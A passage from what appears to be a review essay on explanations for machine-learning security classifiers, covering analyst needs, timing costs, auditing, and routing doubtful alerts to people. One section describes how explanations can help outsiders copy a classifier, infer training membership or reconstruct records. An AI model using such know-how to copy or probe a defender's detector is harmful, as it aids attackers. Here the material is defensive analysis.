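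This distinction limits how much a better explanation method could help. An attribution that names the Java version would be faithful, but it would not help an analyst who needs to know that the company keeps that version on purpose. No explanation of the classifier can contain this fact, because the classifier never received it. A faithful attribution could be more useful for a false alarm in the strict sense, because it might show that the classifier reacted to something irrelevant.

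Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that a good alarm should be reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable. Mink and colleagues' participants also asked for context. Both samples were small, and neither team claims its sample is representative, but the evidence that analysts need context as well as explanations is fairly convincing because the two teams found it independently and with different participants.

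Practitioners may disagree about how serious false alarms are. Alahmadi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues in which practitioners did not consider false positives a significant issue. The two kinds of false positive might explain part of the disagreement, since an analyst may not blame the tool for a benign trigger.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Interviews record what people say they want, which may differ from what would help them. Analysts may also find it hard to say how they reach a decision. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of one security operations center judged whether real alarms from their own workplace pointed to a true security problem, and gave their reasons. Their decisions were correct in 83% of cases, but they rarely gave a correct justification.

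The 83% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the alarms were false. If five out of six were, someone who always answered "false" would score as well. The gap between the analysts' decisions and their justifications is more informative. Researchers often judge explanations against experts' reasons, as Kalakoti and colleagues did with the features their analysts named. If analysts are often right for reasons they can't state correctly, an explanation that matches their stated reasons may not describe how the analysts decide, let alone how the classifier does. The sample was small and from one center, so other teams may do better.

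To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers would have to give the same alerts to two comparable groups of analysts, one with explanations and one without, and count each group's errors. Some of the explanations would have to be deliberately wrong. Suppose both groups judge 85 of 100 alerts correctly, but the analysts with explanations feel surer of their answers. The explanations would then have raised confidence without improving decisions. If wrong explanations raised confidence as much as right ones, analysts would be less likely to check a mistaken verdict.

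The interviews by Bhusal, Mink, Alahmadi and their colleagues were not designed to test whether explanations help analysts decide. An experiment by Adebayo and colleagues with 200 participants came closer, and its explanations did not help people find shortcuts they had not been told about. But the participants were judging image classifiers, which is quite different from working through security alerts. The claim that explanations help analysts is therefore plausible for some alerts but still lacks good evidence.

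### Machine time and reading time

*Too Much to Trust?* (2025) describes a tension between interpretability and usability in security operations. Analysts work under time pressure, so an explanation has to be quick, relevant and easy to understand. One of Warnecke and colleagues' criteria for a good explanation method is efficiency, meaning that it doesn't delay an expert's normal work. They give LEMNA as an example of an inefficient method because it took about an hour to explain an app with 530,000 features, the largest in the DAMD dataset. On an average app from that dataset, relevance propagation took 0.013 seconds, Integrated Gradients 0.69 and LIME 0.74.

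Warnecke and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit such differences by submitting inputs chosen to slow the explanations down. With a method like LEMNA, a few very large apps could keep a server busy for a working day.

In 2026, Shreekumar and colleagues timed each method on a laptop. The table shows how many seconds each one took to process a whole test set, one input at a time.

| Input | Gradient | XSEC | Integrated Gradients | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA |
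|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF files | 0.7 | 3.4 | 10.9 | 194 | 402 | 2,297 |
| Phishing websites | 0.7 | 1.4 | 10.6 | 18 | 43 | 517 |
| Network intrusion | 1.5 | 4.6 | 27.6 | 40 | 294 | 1,061 |
| Windows malware | 1.5 | 6.6 | 21.2 | 357 | 1,872 | – |
| Network attack types | 2.4 | 5.2 | 13.5 | 28 | 171 | – |

XSEC is much faster than LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, but the plain gradient is faster than XSEC on every dataset. Even LIME needs only about a tenth of a second per PDF on a test set of about 2,000 files. For feature tables of this size, speed is therefore a weak reason to replace a classifier with one that explains itself. The slowest result was about two hours on the network intrusion data, for xNIDS, an explanation method for intrusion detectors.

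Reading explanations takes far longer than computing them. If a security operations center receives 1,000 alerts a day and an analyst spends 30 seconds on each explanation, the reading takes 8.3 hours, a full working day for one person. If all the alerts were about PDFs, LIME would compute the explanations in 97 seconds, XSEC in less than two seconds and LEMNA in about 19 minutes. Switching from LIME to XSEC would save about a minute and a half of computing time, but it would save reading time only if XSEC's explanations were also quicker to read.

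The explanations would save the analyst time overall if they saved more than 8.3 hours elsewhere. Shortening the investigation of one alert in ten by five minutes, for instance, would offset the time they take. Nobody in the interview studies measured such savings, but Bhusal and colleagues cite a study in which analysts hesitated to use explanation methods, partly because investigations would take longer.

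The same arithmetic supports checking explanations automatically. Running LIME with five random seeds instead of one on all 1,000 PDFs would take about eight minutes of computing time. A program could then hide features that appear in only one or two of the five lists, which would give the analyst less to read. This would remove some noise, but not errors that recur in every run.

On raw bytecode, the computing time is no longer negligible. LEMNA takes an average of 690 seconds per app, so explaining 1,000 apps would keep one machine busy for eight days. A team working with raw bytecode has to use a faster method, explain fewer alerts or buy more machines.

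### What explanations give away

An explanation contains information about the classifier that someone outside the organization may be able to use. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of this problem. Thirteen cover model extraction, in which an outsider builds a copy of the classifier. Nine cover membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. Four cover model inversion, which reconstructs all or part of a private record. One study belongs to two groups.

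A linear detector shows why explanations make detectors easier to copy. Suppose its score is f(x) = w · x + b, with one weight for each of the 135 PDF features. Its gradient is w, so one gradient explanation reveals all 135 weights. Someone who received only scores would need 136 well-chosen queries to work out the weights and the constant b, and someone who received only labels would need many more.

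Copying a deep network takes more than one query, but gradient explanations can still greatly reduce the number needed. In an experiment by Milli and colleagues, reported by Oksuz and colleagues, a copy of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of gradients, because many services return scores, which contain more information than labels. A study on security data found that copying was also more effective with counterfactual explanations than with predictions alone.

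An attacker with a copy of a malware classifier can test new files without alerting the defender. A malware author could use membership inference to learn whether the defender had already collected a particular sample. Inversion may matter more when the inputs contain private material, such as a customer's documents or network records. Explanations could also help someone who can plant files in the training data, by showing which features the classifier relies on. Such poisoning attacks fall outside the three groups that Oksuz and colleagues cover.

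The useful measure is how much the explanation adds to what the attacker could already do:

leakage = success with predictions and explanations − success with predictions alone

The attacker's other knowledge and number of queries must be the same in both cases. Oksuz and colleagues found that many studies also change something else, such as how the attacker chooses queries, so part of the reported success may not come from the explanations.

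A supplier can't solve the problem just by switching explanations off, because an outsider who receives scores can run LIME on them. Explanations given to legitimate users can also leak, for example when someone shares or steals a report. Limiting the number of queries would not prevent that, so a security team should store explanation reports as carefully as other sensitive records. Publishing a decision tree that summarizes the whole classifier is particularly risky because the owner can't take it back.

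Adding noise to explanations is not a dependable defense either. Oksuz and colleagues describe an image experiment in which simple noise changed the copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. They conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and that no defense works everywhere. Bhusal and colleagues suggest training the classifier with differential privacy, which protects training records by limiting how much any one of them can affect the result. However, it doesn't stop anyone from copying the classifier's behavior.

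Faithful explanations are useful to attackers as well as analysts. For example, DeepAID's nearest harmless file shows an analyst which changes would alter the verdict, and a malware author would want the same information. An unfaithful explanation would reveal less, but it would also mislead the analyst. The sensible compromise is usually to give faithful explanations to people inside the organization and restrict who else can request them. This is harder for a company that sells its detector, because attackers can buy it too.

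### Developer, analyst and auditor

How serious these costs are depends on who is asking for the explanation.

| | Developer | Analyst | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has the classifier learned a shortcut? | Is this alert real, and what should happen next? | Does the classifier work as its owner claims? |
| Usual access | Parameters and training data | What the tool displays | Inputs and outputs |
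| Time for one case | Hours, if necessary | Seconds or minutes | Hours, if necessary |
| Most useful material | White-box attributions, tested by retraining | A short list of reasons, with context and similar cases | Explanations computed independently, tested with new queries |
| Main danger | A shortcut that looks harmless | A false lead or too much to read | A model or service built to mislead |

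White-box methods are faster and more stable, but they need the classifier's parameters. Developers can use them, and so can practitioners who share their models. An auditor without the parameters can use them only by training an imitation of the classifier and explaining that. The explanations then describe the imitation, and when Warnecke and colleagues tried this, its top features overlapped only partly with the original's.

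Auditors and thieves can both use queries to train an imitation of a classifier, so an owner who limits queries to prevent copying also makes an honest audit harder. The owner may also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse an audit. Giving a named auditor supervised access to the parameters would avoid this conflict and allow tests that no outsider can run with queries alone.

Attribution research fits analysts' needs least well. A ranked list of 135 features suits a developer, who can look up how often each one occurs in the training data, but an analyst has to decide whether to isolate a computer or close a ticket. Similar past cases might help the analyst more, and a tool can retrieve them without explaining the classifier. The tool would have to make clear that these cases are not an explanation of the verdict, since they may not have influenced it.

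### Referring doubtful cases to a person

A security team could save reading time by letting software handle the clear cases and sending the rest to analysts. Unstable or implausible explanations might help identify the doubtful cases. Two designs from 2026 measure these weaknesses, but neither uses them to decide which files an analyst should see.

*EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) describes a system that accepts some malware verdicts automatically and sends the rest for review. Nti writes that the system treats files with unstable explanations differently, but the implemented rule uses five other quantities. A verdict passes if confidence is at least 0.90, entropy (a measure of uncertainty) is at most 0.50, the probabilities of the two most likely classes differ by at least 0.20, and several models agree closely enough on both the label and its probability. A further check compares the confidence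 with values from files whose labels are known.

These checks largely overlap. With two classes, a confidence of 0.90 puts the classes 0.80 apart and gives an entropy of 0.47, so a file that passes the first test always passes the next two. The decision therefore depends on confidence and on agreement between models. Nti also defines an explanation stability score that compares the top SHAP features before and after a small change to the input, but the system only records it for later inspection.

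On Nti's data, the rule accepted 93.12% of files, and 99.86% of the accepted verdicts were correct. Out of 1,000 files, about 69 would go to an analyst. At 30 seconds per explanation, reading those would take 34 minutes, compared with 8.3 hours for all 1,000. These figures pool three datasets and may be too optimistic for difficult data, because the hardest dataset had only 9,623 files, while the largest had 134,435.

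Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, propose checking explanations against known malware behavior. Their paper sets out a plan and has no results yet. It translates the top features of each explanation into techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalog of what attackers do, and compares them with techniques that a separate tool has identified in the file:

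consistency = 2 × techniques in both sets / (techniques in the first set + techniques in the second)

If an explanation points to two techniques, the other tool found three, and one appears in both sets, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. The analyst would see this score, but only a drift test would send the file for review. That test looks for changes in the data that make the classifier unreliable, and it uses the classifier's scores, not explanations.

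Alharbi and Syed's caution seems justified. They note that a high score shows only that an explanation is plausible, and that a low score may come from gaps in the translation or the reference. They plan to test whether the score separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones among the highest-priority files. A team should want that evidence before it uses explanations to decide where analysts spend their time.

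Referring files to analysts when their explanations are unstable also has problems. LIME's top features for a PDF change so much between runs that a rule requiring them to overlap by half could send nearly every file to an analyst, while the same rule would send none with Integrated Gradients. Measuring stability under small input changes, as Nti does, avoids this problem. But an attacker could still look for a file whose explanation stays stable, or overwhelm the analysts by submitting many files with unstable explanations.

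A stability rule would also have to find errors that low confidence misses. Out of 100,000 files, Nti's system would accept 93,120 and get about 127 of them wrong. Sending a random 1% of the accepted files to analysts would add 931 reviews and include one or two of those errors. At 30 seconds per file, the extra reading would take almost eight hours. Reviewing the 931 files with the least stable explanations instead would take just as long, so the rule would be worth considering if those files contained 20 of the errors, but not if they contained only two.
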